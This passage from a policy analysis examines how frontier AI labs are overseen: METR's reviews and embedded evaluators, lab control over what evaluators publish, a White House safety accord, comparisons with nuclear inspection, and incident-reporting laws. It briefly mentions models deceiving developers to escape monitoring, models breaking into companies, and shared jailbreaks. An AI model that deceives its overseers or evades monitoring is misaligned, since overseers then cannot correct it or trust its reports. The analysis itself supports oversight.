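The right to leave silently could seriously distort a review. Suppose ten labs take part and three have a serious weakness. If two of those three leave after METR privately tells them what it found, the published report will cover eight labs, only one of them with the weakness. Readers would conclude that 12.5 percent of labs have it, when the true figure is 30 percent. METR does not report that any company left in 2026, but it had promised not to disclose departures. Naming the participants at the start would solve this, but fewer might agree to take part. METR may have had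 little choice but to allow silent departures in a first attempt.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals.

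Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it would be evaluating an important supplier. Anthropic would also pay for the work, although it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding existed yet, and there was no standard for what such evaluators could see or had to report.

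On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", President Trump's new term for AI. Under the accord, frontier developers should have internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

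How much the public would learn from outside evaluators was still in dispute. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both labs wanted strict control until at least October 5, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

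Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. That right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. If an inexperienced evaluator misunderstood a model, as may well happen, Anthropic could correct the mistakes in a published reply. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

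Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work inside the company. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but unlike a bank, it can ask its examiners to leave.

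In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a commercial reason but may also be a safety reason if the developers who would benefit are less careful. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they might not have known under the rules of the four-lab review. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see, and METR itself was quite uncertain how to interpret it.

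### The joint statement on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued what Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, calls a rare joint statement. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at each company were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

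Both labs had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They supported the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that is designed to withstand quantum computers and uses mathematics without these weaknesses. They planned to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

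The statement is evidence that the two rivals can coordinate on a danger, but neither examined the other's work. Cooperation was also unusually easy here. The weaknesses were in other people's mathematics, so neither lab had a failure to explain. Both had made similar discoveries, so they could not use the news against each other. Announcing jointly also spared each lab from looking like the only company with such a powerful model. The labs withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how promptly either came forward.

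### What nuclear inspectors have that labs lack

The table compares these arrangements with those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

| Feature | Nuclear utilities | Frontier labs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Voluntary in name, but a utility that left would probably lose its insurance | Voluntary, and a lab could leave METR's four-lab review unannounced |
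| Site visits | About 20 people every two years, including staff from other utilities | Six METR employees inside Anthropic, and no staff from rival labs |
| Grades | 1 to 5 for every site | None, and METR avoided comparisons between labs |
| Peer pressure among chief executives | All of them hear every site's grade once a year | The White House accord provides for regular meetings, but there are no grades to discuss |
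| Insurance | A mutual insurer charges less for plants with top grades | No equivalent found |
| A regulator behind it | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant | No US licensing body, though California and the EU require some incident reports |

Unlike INPO's inspectors, METR's team can stay long enough to see how people behave on an ordinary day. Operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, who had been sleeping on duty, could stay awake during a two-week inspection. But METR's team of six is small for a company of Anthropic's size and complexity, and nobody has a comparable view of all its rivals.

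The lack of grades matters because INPO's influence depends on comparison. METR had the material for such a comparison in early 2026, when it examined four labs in the same month. It could present comparisons privately to the four chief executives and leave them out of its public report. Each executive would then know how their lab compared with the others, and journalists would not be given a ranking.

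A shared insurer would give labs a financial reason to care about one another's tests. If six labs insured each other equally and one lab's model caused $600 million of damage, each would pay $100 million, so each would want to inspect the others before an accident happened. But a break-in during a test that caused little measurable loss would lead to only a small claim, so insurance might do little about the near misses that give the best early warning.

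The largest gap is probably the lack of a regulator. INPO warned Philadelphia Electric, but the company changed its leaders only after the government had closed its plant. In June, the US government showed it could use export controls to take Anthropic's models offline, but its order did not follow from a regular inspection. The Commerce Department has a centre for AI safety, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently had the centre's officials report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about their independence. A lab out of favour with the White House might reasonably worry about how such an inspector would use its secrets.

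Some labs have considered creating a stronger body themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI held talks about the idea. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* adds that the talks began before Amodei's public call for cooperation in September. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea. Without Meta, the body would lack one of the four labs whose models had broken into real companies.

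### Who is outside

xAI is missing from most of these arrangements. It does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not take part in the 2025 cross-tests or the four-lab review, and is not among the companies that METR lists as partners in its risk assessments. Musk did sign the White House accord, so xAI has accepted in principle that an outside evaluator should check its controls. The Chinese developers and France's Mistral are also outside the Forum, the cross-tests and METR's review.

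These gaps matter because the least careful lab can undo much of the other labs' work against misuse and damage their reputations. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

Members might worry that admitting a careless lab would make it look responsible, as membership in Responsible Care did for heavy polluters. That is a good reason not to certify such a lab, but only a weak reason to avoid telling it about a jailbreak. Western nuclear companies made a similar choice after Chernobyl when they accepted Soviet operators as fellow members.

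### Trade secrets, competition law and independence

Reuters reports that labs fear embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The concern is valid, and according to Reuters, the facts needed to judge a model's risk are often the ones a company wants to hide. One proposal would have lab employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

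The second proposal would reduce leaks but also remove much of the benefit of peer inspection, which depends on inspectors who know more than one site. An evaluator who knows only Anthropic cannot tell whether its monitoring is better or worse than OpenAI's. A compromise would keep the teams separate but let a few senior people compare their safety findings under strict confidentiality. Much of what they would need to compare, such as whether anyone watches a hacking test live, would not help a competitor build a better model.

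INPO keeps a plant's problems from the public but shares them with other utilities, whereas AI labs most want to keep their information from each other. Staff from rival labs are therefore the hardest inspectors for a lab to accept, even though they are the best placed to recognise a shared fault.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing warnings than it may seem. The Forum has built legal and technical systems to comply with antitrust rules, and it limits what members can share and how they can use it. Six competitors have exchanged jailbreaks under this arrangement for more than a year. Agreements to delay a model or refuse business with a careless lab are much riskier, because they restrict competition directly. If labs want a body that can punish its members, they will probably need the government to authorise and supervise it.

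The most persistent objection is that the evaluators are not independent. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, only authority that Anthropic could revoke, and close social ties to the people it examines. METR has disclosed such ties, and also that it shares a building with some lab employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable connections would have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long been concerned about AI.

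In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not "adequately" support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly framed to show much about the overall risk. An evaluator that simply wanted to please Anthropic would not have published this, but Anthropic could still ignore the criticism or end METR's access. Money from a common fund, fixed terms and a published reason for any dismissal would protect evaluators' independence better than evidence of good character. Anthropic was due to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

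Even an independent evaluator needs a reliable way to measure risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to verify. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods also make evaluators' results hard to compare. Unlike a nuclear inspector, who can check a valve against its specification, an AI evaluator often has to decide first what the specification should be. This is a reason to publish the evidence, so that others can challenge the evaluator's judgement.

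### What the law now requires

Two laws now require labs to report some incidents, even if they belong to no voluntary scheme. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

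The definition is narrow. It covers losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody would probably not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in this way. The law therefore leaves many near misses to voluntary sharing, which the Forum recommends.

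The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. xAI signed the code's safety chapter. Meta refused to sign the code but must still report serious incidents under the Act. It is less clear whether a lab must report a break-in during a private test, especially if it has not yet offered the model in Europe.

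These laws cover companies that the Forum does not, and a lab cannot quietly opt out of them. But the reports go to officials, and other labs may learn nothing from them. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Irregular's open connection affected several labs within months, so a yearly summary could easily arrive too late. Officials could instead pass on an urgent technical warning without naming the lab, much as INPO does when one plant's fault might exist at another.
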